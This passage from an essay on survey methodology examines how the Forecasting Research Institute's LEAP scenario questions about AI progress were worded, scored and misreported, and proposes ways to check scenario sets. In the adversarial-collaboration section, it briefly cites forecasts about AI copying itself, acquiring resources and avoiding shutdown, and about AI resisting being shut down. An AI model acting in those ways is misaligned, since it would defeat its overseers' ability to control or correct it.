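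The percentage reported for "slow" therefore also covers outcomes that fall short of the slow scenario described in the question. More than half of this respondent's 35% is the probability they give to AI that falls well short of it. Quoting LEAP's 28% beside the text of its slow scenario attaches the number to a description that many respondents may not have expected to come true.

### From beliefs to votes

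Bouchard used Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in Iceland, to explain what confused her about vote shares. Suppose a survey asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that it has erupted again. Nearly all of them will give the same answer, so the true figure will be close to 0% or 100%. A respondent who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not might reasonably answer 100%, which is far above their probability of an eruption. Bouchard could not persuade FRI herself, so she passed the argument on to titotal.

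titotal separated the question FRI had asked, about the share of panellists who would choose each scenario, from two others that readers could confuse with it. One is simply how likely rapid progress is. The other is how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" more often than any other scenario, which can be called the *verdict probability*.

In titotal's example, which reduces the options to "rapid" and "not rapid", a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of saying "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of saying it by mistake if progress isn't. Her verdict probability is

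0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%.

This figure is 13 percentage points above her own belief, and more than two-fifths of the figure comes from verdicts she would consider wrong. This can happen even if the panel doesn't favour "rapid". If the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction, the result is still 28%, because she expects far more worlds in which it could wrongly say "rapid" than in which it could wrongly deny it.

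For the vote share, titotal imagined a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress was rapid and 13 if it wasn't. These counts don't quite fit the percentages, since 90% of 57 is about 51 and 20% is about 11. But the later steps in the post do fit 51 and 11, which give an average of

0.23 × 51 + 0.77 × 11 ≈ 20 people,

or 35% of the panel (36% without rounding to whole people). The slip doesn't affect the argument.

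### What the scoring rule rewards

The best answer to a vote-share question depends on how the researchers will score it. Let *s* be the share of the panel that eventually chooses "rapid" and *x* the respondent's answer. If the penalty is the squared error, the expected penalty is

E[(*s* − *x*)²] = Var(*s*) + (E[*s*] − *x*)².

The respondent can't change the variance, so she does best by answering with the mean, E[*s*], which makes the last term zero. If the penalty is the absolute error, |*s* − *x*|, she does best with the median. Raising her answer slightly brings it closer to the true share if that share is higher and moves it further away if it is lower, so she should stop where the two are equally likely. In titotal's example there is a 77% chance that the share will be 20%, so the median is 20%.

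| Answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (median share) | 1,127 | 16.1 |
| 23% (her belief) | 1,039 | 17.7 |
| 36% (mean share) | 868 | 24.7 |

Under either rule, the best answer differs from her actual belief. According to titotal, LEAP uses squared error, so a respondent who wanted a good score should have answered about 36%.

Squared error also explains Bouchard's volcano example. Someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance, and expects volcanologists to be unanimous and correct, should answer 51%. The vote share equals the probability in this case, and FRI's original wording would have been accurate if the whole panel had expected future panellists to all agree.

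An analyst can try to work backwards from a vote share to a belief. If *a* is the share that would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and *b* the share that would choose it otherwise, then

belief = (expected share − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

Applied to LEAP's 23%, with invented values for *a* and *b*, the formula gives very different results.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it otherwise | Implied belief in rapid progress |
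|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

FRI didn't ask respondents for *a* or *b*, so we can't tell from the survey which row is closest. But a respondent who thought rapid progress more likely than not, and still expected it to get 23% of the vote, would have to think that fewer than half of the panel would recognise it if it happened. FRI's conclusion that the average expert doubted the AI companies' forecasts is therefore fairly safe, even though 23% is not the experts' probability of rapid progress.

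### Which question did respondents answer?

All this assumes that respondents answered the question as FRI wrote it, and titotal doubted that many did. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what FRI was asking. After comparing what three scenarios said about robots, novels and laboratories, a respondent was unlikely to average hypothetical votes. One superforecaster admitted to having misread the question. FRI had described it as a verdict probability in a footnote and as a plain probability in the main text. It had also already dropped a different question, on students' use of AI, because so many people misinterpreted it.

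The published averages may therefore mix several quantities. The original report happened to be accurate for respondents who gave their own beliefs, but correcting the text can't separate them from those who predicted a vote.

### Why FRI asked about a vote

FRI had good reasons to ask such an awkward question. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came closest, so FRI can't mark a respondent's own belief right or wrong. Counting votes instead lets it compare the accuracy of different groups over several years, one of LEAP's main purposes, and reward people who predict well. Murphy acknowledged that some people find the format unintuitive, but defended it because it allows such rewards.

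The format also draws on the judgement of the group. Ezra Karger of FRI gave the example of Bob, who will insist in 2030 that progress was rapid no matter what happens. Bob can still usefully predict what his colleagues will say, and the researchers can reward him if he is right. A commenter under titotal's post added that asking about other people's opinions can encourage honesty when respondents feel pressure to give an acceptable answer.

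titotal accepted much of this but argued that one question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Suppose that two people expect half of the panel to choose "rapid" over "not rapid". One thinks rapid progress has an even chance and trusts the panel to recognise it. The other thinks the panel will answer at random. Their answers are identical, although the second person's answer contains no information about AI.

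Karger also objected that the error had little effect on the report, which had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that one bad question out of 18 didn't discredit the rest. But only a few of the 18 concerned AI progress as a whole, and FRI had cited this one twice in its announcement. The question was important to readers because it tried to cover everything at once, which also made it difficult to write.

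### The correction

By early December 2025, FRI had changed the report in three places. The earlier version said the average expert gave a "23% chance" that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. The revised version said the average expert expected 23% of LEAP's panellists to say that the world most closely mirrored that scenario. FRI made the same change in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now also describes the 28% as the share of panellists who will find reality closest to the slow scenario.

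The new wording matches the question, but an automatically generated summary in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* still says that experts give very rapid progress a 23% chance. The corrected sentence is also harder to use, because knowing what experts think other experts will say doesn't tell readers what the experts themselves expect of AI.

titotal proposed asking for the missing beliefs directly, with three questions:

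- What chance do you give to slow, medium and rapid progress?
- What is the chance that each of these will be the panel's most common answer?
- If progress really is rapid in your view, what percentage of the panel will agree? (The survey would repeat this for the other scenarios.)

Researchers can score the verdict question, while the first question records what respondents believe about AI. Researchers can also check the answers against each other. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the panel to be wrong one time in ten should give a "rapid" verdict a chance of about 28%. If they answer 23% instead, they may have repeated their own belief. If three questions were too many, titotal would drop one of the two about the panel.

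The question about agreement is harder to score than titotal suggests, because it depends on what the respondent will think in 2030. FRI would have to ask each respondent again that year and could score only the scenario they considered true at that time. The first question also needs a rule for outcomes outside the set. If respondents have to divide 100% among slow, medium and rapid, "slow" will again include stagnation. Asking about beliefs directly therefore solves the problem of votes, but the scenarios still don't cover every outcome.

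### A survey that asked for the verdict

Karger and colleagues put almost the same three scenarios to economists and others in a survey that began in October 2025, before the dispute over LEAP. They asked respondents to imagine a panel of AI experts, economists and policy specialists at the end of 2030, and to give the probability that each scenario would be "the most commonly selected option among the panel of experts". They also asked respondents to allow for uncertainty about AI's abilities and for disagreement among the experts.

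This question calls for a probability, unlike LEAP's original question, but a verdict can hide how divided the panel is. If 40% choose "slow", 35% "moderate" and 25% "rapid", the verdict is "slow", even though 60% of the panel chose a faster scenario.

Before respondents answered, the researchers also showed them preliminary results from LEAP, in which the average expert expected 30% of panellists to choose "slow", 48% "moderate" and 22% "rapid". This gave respondents a hint, and it may also have confused them, because the figures were vote shares, while the researchers wanted verdict probabilities.

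Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Of the economists, 43 studied growth and technology, 24 studied AI, and only two came from a group of especially well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. The economists were younger and more often European than those on the invitation list, so the researchers weighted their answers by experience and continent.

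| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Moderate or rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 61.4% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% | 62.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 55.0% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 59.1% |

These averages hide wide disagreement. About a quarter of the economists gave "slow" 60% or more, and another quarter gave it less than 17%.

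In an appendix, Karger and colleagues compare the median answers to their survey with those from a February 2026 LEAP round, which used a shorter version of the survey.

| Group | Slow, economists' survey | Slow, LEAP | Rapid, economists' survey | Rapid, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39.9% | 25.0% | 10% | 20% |
| All experts | 30.0% | 23.7% | 10% | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 40.5% | 26.0% | 10% | 15% |
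| Public | 30.0% | 28.0% | 19% | 20% |

The researchers suggest that who answered, or when, may explain the differences. The mix of professions can't be the whole explanation, because the gap is just as clear among economists alone. LEAP collected all its answers in February and early March 2026, while the other survey had been collecting answers since October, and some respondents may have seen new AI systems in the meantime.

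Habit could also have played a part. LEAP's panellists had predicted vote shares for these scenarios the summer before, and some may have done so again. With the 70% and 15% panel from the earlier example, a 10% verdict probability for "rapid" becomes a vote share of

0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 20.5%,

which is very close to the LEAP figure. But the same calculation turns the economists' 39.9% for "slow" into 37%, well above LEAP's 25%, so confusion between the two quantities can't explain the whole difference.

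### Do most respondents expect significant progress?

Karger and colleagues list as their first finding that a majority of respondents predicted significant AI progress by 2030, with the average economist giving moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% probability. A figure caption describes the same answers as the probability that a scenario will most closely describe the real world. Both descriptions omit the imagined panel that was in the question. Morningstar, an investment research company, reported the figure to its readers as a 61% probability that economists assign.

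The 61.4% is an average probability, not the share of economists who expect such progress. It also depends heavily on where "slow" ends. Under the best-match rule, AI that falls short of the moderate scenario still counts as moderate if it comes closer to that scenario than to the slow one, so moving the slow scenario moves the dividing line.

Suppose that AI completes 40-hour tasks in the moderate scenario, and that an economist gives these probabilities for 2030: 20% for less than 10 hours, 18.6% for 10 to 20, 15% for 20 to 30, 10% for 30 to 40, and 36.4% for more than 40. If she measures closeness by ratio, her answer depends on the slow scenario as follows.

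| Slow scenario | Dividing line | "Moderate or rapid" |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | 10 hours | 80.0% |
| 10 hours | 20 hours | 61.4% |
| 22.5 hours | 30 hours | 46.4% |

An author could turn her reported majority into a minority by making the slow scenario more ambitious, even if the moderate scenario and her own forecast stayed the same. In all of these versions, the reported figure differs from her probability of 36.4% that AI will reach the moderate scenario's 40 hours.

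The slower scenario that Bouchard wanted would therefore strengthen the headline, as long as it replaced the existing one and didn't itself influence respondents. If her reading of the current set is right, some of the 38.6% for "slow" also covers considerable progress, so the headline understates how much progress the economists expect. Tereick reads "slow" as close to the AI of 2025, in which case an outcome just over the dividing line might be a fairly modest improvement.

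Either way, nearly everyone would consider an outcome closer to "moderate" than to "slow" an advance on 2025. This supports the general claim that respondents expected progress, but the support is weaker for the word "significant" and for the exact percentage. Two of the three scenarios count towards the headline figure, so a respondent who knew nothing and split the probability equally would report 67% for moderate or rapid progress. All four groups reported less than that, and the superforecasters' majority was especially weak, at 55%.

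### Reporting the result

The Forecasting Research Institute reported its panel's later forecast of AGI more carefully. In spring 2026, it asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and wrote that the median expert gave this an 80% chance. But the heading above that text omits the panel's agreement and says that most experts expect AGI before 2100. Headings and headlines are the most likely places for this omission, so an accurate sentence should be short enough for others to copy.

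A report of such a percentage should state who answered and when, whether the number is a probability or a share of votes, who will judge the outcome, and what the slowest and fastest scenarios include. For the economists' survey, it could read: "Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists gave an average probability of 61% that a panel of experts in 2030 would most often choose 'moderate' or 'rapid' as the closest description of AI's abilities. The other option, 'slow', included no progress at all."

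## Checking a scenario set before the survey runs

Authors can find many of these faults before any respondent sees the question. The checks below start with those that take the least effort. The order also matters because people who have read the scenarios can no longer give a forecast free of their influence.

### The authors record their own forecasts

Each author should first write down, alone, what they expect AI to be able to do by the end date. After drafting three scenarios, they should divide 100% probability among five futures: the three scenarios, less progress than the slowest, and more progress than the fastest. They should also mark each ability in the slowest scenario as something AI can or can't do today.

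This takes about an hour and shows the authors where their scenario set may have problems. Suppose that three of them give 2%, 3% and 5% to progress slower than their slowest scenario. They may be right, so the figures don't prove that the scenario is too fast. But the authors now know that they all consider slower progress very unlikely, and that respondents may disagree. If one author says 3% and another says 30%, the team has found a disagreement that might otherwise have come up only after publication.

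Marking the scenarios against today's AI would have helped FRI, which summarised its slow scenario in two very different ways. A dated record would also have given Murphy better evidence when Bouchard asked whether the authors had built their own forecasts into the survey.

The check works badly if all the authors think alike, because they have no differing figures to compare. It is also weak if they fill in the numbers after settling the text, because by then they have an incentive to find it balanced.

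### Opponents rewrite the draft

People who expect much less or much more progress than the authors should make the same five-part forecast and then propose changes. The closest precedent is an *adversarial collaboration* run by FRI, in which people who disagreed about the danger of AI worked together to find out why they disagreed and what evidence would change their minds.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week discussion in April and May 2023 between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks. On each call, they had to summarise each other's views before looking for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the long-term risk.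 FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls.

The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three credited policymakers' response to AI rather than anything the sceptics had said. Resolving the best crux the project found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. FRI's team later published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

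Critics of a scenario set don't need to agree on a forecast, but each side does need to recognise its own expectations in the text. The project was more successful at something close to this. In a survey at the end, both groups listed the best arguments for each side, and their lists largely matched.

The project also shows how easy it is to recruit opponents who disagree about the wrong topic. FRI chose people who disagreed about catastrophe, but their forecasts were similar on some questions about AI's abilities.

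| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' median | Worried group's median |
|---|---|---|
| A milestone in AI coding | 70% | 65% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 10% |
| A robot assembles a complicated model car | 5% | 20% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% |

The sceptics were slightly more optimistic about coding and mathematics. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. An author who invites critics because of their views on danger could therefore gather a group that expects much the same AI in 2030. It is safer to ask a few dozen candidates for a numerical forecast and invite people from both ends of the range. A candidate's group alone is a poor guide to their forecast, since one of the sceptics put the chance of the model-car robot at 75%.

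Opponents can also imagine different events when they read the same sentence. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless incident that only technically meets the definition. Each side should therefore describe the least impressive event it would accept as fulfilling each part of a scenario. If one side accepts a robot that loads a dishwasher once in a demonstration video and the other requires the robot to go a month without breaking a plate, the sentence needs more detail.

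Sarma and colleagues recommend finding out whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. In a scenario set, disagreement about what AI can do today belongs in the description of the starting point, and disagreement about what it will do next should appear as different scenarios.

One side can dominate the drafting by working harder. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant spent 31. The institute also reports in its summary that the sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines and answered email more readily. If the drafters accept changes as they arrive, the more diligent side will get more of its wording into the text. Each side should be allowed to request the same number of changes, and both should see the final version.

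If the medians were typical, the 22 participants spent a total of about 1,200 hours on the project. They generated about 250 ideas for cruxes, of which FRI turned 33 into quick forecasting questions and only four into detailed ones. Checking a scenario set needs much less work, perhaps four critics for a day each, but its writers should expect to discard most of what the critics propose.

The harshest critics may not take part. FRI picked its sceptics partly for being collaborative, and staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended many of the worried participants. People who think the exercise is misguided, as Dietterich thought of the AI Impacts survey, are hard to recruit and may be the ones who would notice that a scenario is missing. Critics who do take part can settle a disagreement by agreeing on vague wording. Neither side will object to "AI is useful for many research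 tasks", because each can read its own forecast into it.

### Each ability is compared with the evidence

The survey team should then check the scenarios line by line. For each ability, they should record the best result so far, its date, success rate and cost, and at least one forecast from outside the team. This shows whether AI has already passed the slowest scenario, and whether that scenario puts a distant achievement among much easier ones, as Bouchard thought LEAP's did with household robots.

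Specialists in expert elicitation, which turns experts' judgements into probabilities, prepare similar material. NICE DSU's *TSD 26*, guidance for health researchers on estimating long-term patient survival, calls for an "evidence dossier" that experts read before making any judgements. Whoever writes the dossier can slant it by choosing which evidence to include, so the critics from the previous step should check it.

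Checking a dozen abilities might take two or three days, and someone has to repeat the work shortly before the survey opens. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that AI scores become too high to measure further progress. An AI's training data may also include the test questions, in which case a high score overstates what the AI can do.

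Outside forecasts may also be about something easier or harder than the scenario. FRI's question about the model car came from Metaculus and counted a single successful demonstration, whereas LEAP's scenarios generally required AI to be as reliable as a professional, so a forecast for the FRI question is weak evidence about a LEAP scenario. Public forecasts also have their own biases. Sarma and colleagues note that the framing of a question can shift AGI estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. It is therefore much better to use two or three forecasts from different sources than to rely on one.

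### Pilot readers judge each scenario alone

Next, the survey designers show each scenario to a separate small group, without its label or the other scenarios. Readers can't tell whether the designers consider the scenario slow, so they have to judge it from its contents.

They should rate how far each scenario is from what AI can do today, from 0 for no change to 100 for AI that outperforms people at everything. They should also estimate how likely it is that AI will be at least that capable overall by the end date.

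Answers to the first question show whether the scenarios are unevenly spaced. Suppose the average ratings are 45 for the slowest scenario, 60 for the middle one and 95 for the fastest. Readers then see a gap of 45 points between today and the slowest scenario, but only 15 between the slowest and the middle. Calling the slowest scenario "slow" would be misleading, because readers place it almost halfway up the scale.

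The second question measures how much probability readers give to futures that the set leaves out. If readers give the slowest scenario a 60% chance of being reached or exceeded, they give a 40% chance to AI falling short of it. LEAP's question couldn't separate this share from the rest of the probability given to "slow".

Small groups make the results imprecise. With 20 readers in each group and a typical standard deviation of 25 percentage points in their answers, the standard error of each group's average is 25/√20, or 5.6 points. A difference of less than about 16 points between two groups could easily be chance. Three groups of 20 also use up 60 people who shouldn't answer the real survey afterwards, which is a serious loss if the panel has only a few hundred experts.

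Having people read each scenario alone, without its label, removes the influence of the labels and the other scenarios. The description itself can still influence them, since they may assume that researchers wouldn't ask about a future they found absurd.

### Respondents explain what they understood

Survey researchers use *cognitive interviewing* to find out how people interpret a question. The interviewer asks someone to answer it while thinking aloud, or asks follow-up questions afterward. Eight or ten one-hour interviews usually reveal the most common misunderstandings.

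General questions such as "Was that clear?" are of little use, because experts don't like to admit confusion. Asking for details works better:

- What is the least that AI could do for you to say this scenario had come true?
- Which parts of it can AI already do?
- Name something the description doesn't mention that this AI could do, and something it couldn't.
- Out of 100 attempts, how many would it get right?
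- What does your percentage refer to?

Several of these questions would have been useful for LEAP. Bouchard noticed that some people count an ability as achieved when AI can do the task at all, even if it writes a novel that nobody would want to read, while others have a good novel in mind. People also disagree about whether a system that succeeds 80% of the time "can" do something. Asking the last question on the list might have revealed that some respondents were reporting their own beliefs rather than predicting a vote.

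People read more carefully when someone is sitting opposite them, so an interview can make a question look clearer than it is. The experts that Murphy and colleagues surveyed spent a median of 44 minutes on each round of five or six questions, or seven to nine minutes per question. That included writing an explanation, which averaged 92 words, and leaves little time to read three and a half pages of scenarios. The interviewer should therefore let people answer at their normal speed and ask about it afterwards.

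If respondents understand every sentence but not what kind of answer to give, the authors can add an exercise instead of rewriting the scenarios. NICE DSU recommends training experts to make probability judgements and giving them a practice question before the real ones. A practice question about a vote on something familiar would show who had misunderstood the format.

### Placing the scenarios on a pilot's forecasts

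The pilot can also show where the scenarios lie in relation to what people expect. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that AI can complete 4-hour tasks today, and that a draft survey offers scenarios in which it can complete tasks of 40, 160 or 640 hours in 2030. The survey designers recruit ten people who expect slow progress and ten who expect fast progress. Before seeing any scenario, each person gives the task lengths that they think AI has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling short of in 2030. The designers turn each person's answers into a probability distribution, average the distributions within each group, and then average the two results.

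| Longest task in 2030 | Slow-progress group | Fast-progress group | Both, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 hours | 22% | 2% | 12% |
| 5 to 10 hours | 26% | 4% | 15% |
| 10 to 20 hours | 20% | 8% | 14% |
| 20 to 40 hours | 14% | 12% | 13% |
| 40 to 80 hours | 8% | 16% | 12% |
| 80 to 160 hours | 5% | 19% | 12% |
| 160 to 320 hours | 3% | 17% | 10% |
| 320 to 640 hours | 1% | 12% | 6.5% |
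| Over 640 hours | 1% | 10% | 5.5% |

The share below the slowest scenario of 40 hours is

12 + 15 + 14 + 13 = 54%,

while only 5.5% lies above the fastest. The draft is badly lopsided. Even the people who expect fast progress put 26% below its slowest scenario.

The authors can fix this by moving the ends until about the same share lies beyond each. In this pilot, 12% lies below 5 hours and 12% above 320. If they measure distance by ratio, the middle scenario belongs at √(5 × 320) = 40 hours, which was the slowest scenario in the draft, and each step is eightfold.

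| | Draft: 40, 160 and 640 hours | Repaired: 5, 40 and 320 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Below the slowest scenario | 54% | 12% |
| Above the fastest scenario | 5.5% | 12% |
| Closest to the slowest | 66% | 34% |
| Closest to the middle | 22% | 38% |
| Closest to the fastest | 12% | 28% |

The last three rows are based on the assumptions that respondents choose the closest scenario by ratio and that probability is spread evenly, also by ratio, within each range of the pilot table. The repaired set still leaves out some of each group's probability, but the share is the same for both. The slow-progress group has 22% below the set and 2% above it, and the fast-progress group has 2% below and 22% above.

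This balances the set by the standard of expert opinion, and the result depends on whose opinions the authors collected. Suppose they had recruited 15 people from the fast-progress side and five from the other, and had counted everyone equally. They would have found 40% below the draft's slowest scenario and 8% above its fastest, and the draft would have looked less faulty than it was. The survey report should therefore say how the authors chose the pilot group.

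The pilot questions also have to cover unlikely outcomes directly. LEAP usually asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and FRI fits a distribution to them. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that this relies on an assumption about the tails, the improbable outcomes at either end. Two people can give the same three percentiles and still disagree widely about the chance of a standstill, so the pilot in the example also asks for the 5th and 95th percentiles.

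If a scenario set spans only the range of each person's single best guess, it will usually be too narrow, because people are also unsure of their own forecasts. In LEAP's forecasts of the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, individual uncertainty accounted for 53% of the total variance and disagreement between experts for 47%. The middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%, but the middle half of the combined distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%.

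Murphy and colleagues also note that combining forecasts in this way doesn't necessarily give the most accurate prediction. This matters little here, because they want to learn which futures people take seriously, not predict which one will happen.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, includes templates and software for collecting probability distributions from groups of experts. In a workshop, experts typically write down their own judgements, discuss them and then agree on a single distribution. Scenario writers can use the individual judgements and the discussion to check their set, but should be wary of the agreed distribution, since a compromise may hide the extreme views that the set has to accommodate.

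The pilot should cover two or three abilities that seem likely to advance at different speeds, because one measure can't place a whole scenario. Suppose the slowest scenario falls at the 12th percentile of the forecasts for software but at the 60th for household robots. The pilot group then thinks that AI will more likely than not fall short of the "slow" scenario in robotics. The survey team can rewrite the sentence about robots and leave the rest unchanged.

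Each description must also be matched to a number, and if the authors choose that number, their expectations can influence the scenario set again. It is better to ask the pilot readers from the previous steps how long a task the AI in each description could complete, and to use their average.

### Choosing a repair

Moving the scenarios is often the best repair because it adds nothing for respondents to read. But it may not be enough, or the researchers may want to keep a text they used in earlier years. The alternatives differ greatly in their drawbacks.

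| Repair | Fault it corrects | Extra work for respondents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual options at both ends | No answer for futures outside the set | About 20 words | Respondents tend to give them too little |
| Stagnation scenario | No description of little or no progress | One sentence to a page | Raises the slow end's total unless the fast end gains an option too |
| More steps | Wide gaps between scenarios | Up to 300 words for each new description | Harder to compare the descriptions |
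| Numbers instead of names | Loaded labels | None | The order still shows which scenario is in the middle |
| Separate questions by domain | Abilities that advance at different speeds | Several answers instead of one | Doesn't show which combinations people expect |
| Open numerical question | Limits and hints set by the options | One short question | Covers a single ability |

The choice between a residual option and a stagnation scenario can depend on the pilot results. In the draft set above, more than half of the group's belief would fall under "less progress than any of these", which is too vague a phrase for the most popular answer. In the repaired set, 12% would fall there, which is more reasonable. As a rough rule, a future that gets more than 15% or 20% in the pilot should have its own description.

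The description of a standstill can be short. Crisford's version took one sentence because it referred to the AI of 2025 instead of describing it. But a single sentence may look like an afterthought next to three detailed pages, so if the other scenarios are long, the standstill needs a few concrete examples too.

A survey can offer seven answers with only three scenario descriptions by adding "between the first and the second", "between the second and the third", and a residual option at each end. This gives respondents about 40 more words to read. Because it adds the same number of options on both sides of the middle, respondents' tendency to give options equal shares doesn't favour slow or fast progress, although it still flattens the answers.

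If the authors write another full scenario, it should differ from the existing ones. Scenario planners sometimes score many candidate futures on several dimensions and keep the group whose two most similar members are as far apart as possible. Suppose software and robots are each scored from 0 to 3, and the existing scenarios are at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (3, 3). If distance is the sum of the differences in the two scores, neighbouring scenarios are 3 apart. A new scenario with much better software but no better robots, at (3, 0), is also 3 from each of the others. A scenario halfway between the first two would be only 1.5 from each of them.

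The new scenario would suit the LEAP panellist who expected rapid progress in most fields but not in robotics. However, the method doesn't account for likelihood, so a scenario with highly advanced robots running today's software, at (0, 3), would meet its criteria equally well. The authors should use it only on candidates that someone in the pilot takes seriously.

Asking about each domain separately is the most thorough way to deal with bundled abilities, but it takes the most time. At seven to nine minutes each, five questions would fill an entire LEAP round. Respondents would finish faster if they didn't have to write explanations, but FRI would lose the information in them.

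Long surveys may also cause experts to drop out. The number of experts completing LEAP fell by 23% between the first round, which contained the scenario question, and the second, but by only 4% between the second and the third. The scenario question may not have caused the larger drop, since people who lose interest in a panel often leave early. Still, a panel that has to last for years can't include many difficult questions without risking the loss of too many experts.

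Of these repairs, adding an open numerical question gives the most benefit for the effort. The question sets no slowest or fastest answer, so someone who expects a standstill can enter today's figure, and researchers can score the answers. It should come before the scenarios so that they can't influence the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for both numerical and scenario forecasts in its spring 2026 round, so a survey can include both without becoming unmanageable.

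A panel like LEAP could sensibly ask one open question about software and one about robots, then present three numbered scenarios that start near today's AI, with a residual option at each end. The survey team should then interview a few more people, because the repairs will have added untested wording.

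## Testing a scenario set with the answers and with events

Checking a draft can reveal a missing scenario or a loaded label, but researchers have to vary the scenario set during the survey to measure how much it affects the panel's answers. They can then compare the scenario answers with the same people's answers to other questions and, as the end date approaches, with what AI can do.

### Giving respondents different versions

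The versions in a split-ballot experiment should differ in only one respect. The end date, the conditions on cost and reliability, the order of the questions and the survey dates should stay the same. Randomising within each profession also helps, because it keeps one version from going to most of the economists by chance.

Some changes to a scenario set alter what an answer means, which makes the results easy to misread. If researchers replace LEAP's slow scenario with a standstill, fewer outcomes will be closest to the slowest scenario, so its share should fall even if the wording influences nobody. Researchers therefore need a quantity that means the same thing in both versions.

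| Change to the set | What should stay the same if the change has no effect |
|---|---|
| Remove the labels | The share of each scenario |
| Add "less progress than any of these" | The total for the new option and "slow" |
| Add a described standstill below "slow" | The total for the standstill and "slow" |
| Add a scenario beyond "rapid" | The total for "rapid" and the new scenario |
| Replace the slowest or fastest scenario | A numerical forecast that follows the scenarios |

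The second and third changes are most useful together. Both split the slow end in two, so partition dependence should add some probability there in each case. If the described standstill raises the slow end's total by much more than the residual option does, the description itself must be causing the difference.

The numerical forecast helps to separate two kinds of influence. In the inflation experiment, moving the ranges changed the percentages people gave but had no significant effect on the single figure they gave afterwards. If the same happened with AI scenarios, the set would be distorting how experts express their beliefs. If the later figure also changed, the scenarios would have influenced the experts' forecasts of AI itself, which is closer to what Bouchard feared.

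### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose that *d* is the smallest difference between two versions that the researchers want to detect and *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers. The number of people needed for each version is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *d*².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. If *σ* is 25 percentage points, the formula becomes 9,800/*d*². A difference of 5 points needs 392 people per version, and one of 10 points needs 98. A panel of 280 split in two can detect a difference of

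√(9,800 / 140) ≈ 8 points.

This would be enough to test the strongest form of Bouchard's objection. If describing a standstill restored the 27 points that the invented panel B moved away from slow progress, the effect would be detectable with 14 people per version. But the whole panel would probably be too small to detect the 5-point effect of partition dependence in the earlier example.

Whether a survey can detect a difference between versions depends as much on the spread of the answers as on the size of the panel. In LEAP's February 2026 round, the middle half of the experts gave the slow scenario between 11.5% and 30.9%, which would imply a standard deviation of about 14 points if the answers were normally distributed. Detecting a difference of 5 points would then take about 130 people per version, and the round had 231 experts. The economists in the separate survey disagreed much more.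 Their middle half ranged from 17.4% to 60%, which implies a standard deviation of about 32 points on the same assumption, so the same test would need about 625 people per version. These figures are rough because real answers are skewed, and a pilot would give better ones.

A repeated panel also lets researchers adjust for each person's answers from earlier rounds. If earlier and current answers correlate at 0.6, the adjustment removes 36% of the variance and reduces the requirement from 392 to about 251.

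Expert panels are too small to test many changes at once. Dividing 280 people among five versions leaves 56 for each, enough to detect only differences of 13 points or more. Comparing four new versions with the original also raises the risk of at least one false alarm from 5% to almost 19% if the comparisons are independent. The researchers should choose the one or two most important changes and say in advance which difference they will treat as the main result.

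They could test the other changes on the public first. LEAP's February round had 706 members of the public, enough to detect a difference of about 5 points between two versions. A change that had a large effect on the public would be worth testing on experts. But the effect on experts may differ in size, since knowledge seems to make people somewhat less susceptible, and a change that affects only specialists could look harmless in a test on the public.

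A small experiment that finds no significant difference between versions doesn't show that the scenario set is neutral. With 140 people per version, a measured difference of 3 points has a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 9. The survey report should include that interval, because "no significant effect" alone would hide that the shift could be as large as 9 points.

### Comparing answers to different questions

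Researchers can run consistency checks on answers they already have, without extra versions of the survey. In one of the simplest checks, respondents' forecasts under each scenario, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities, should add up to the forecast they give without assuming any scenario.

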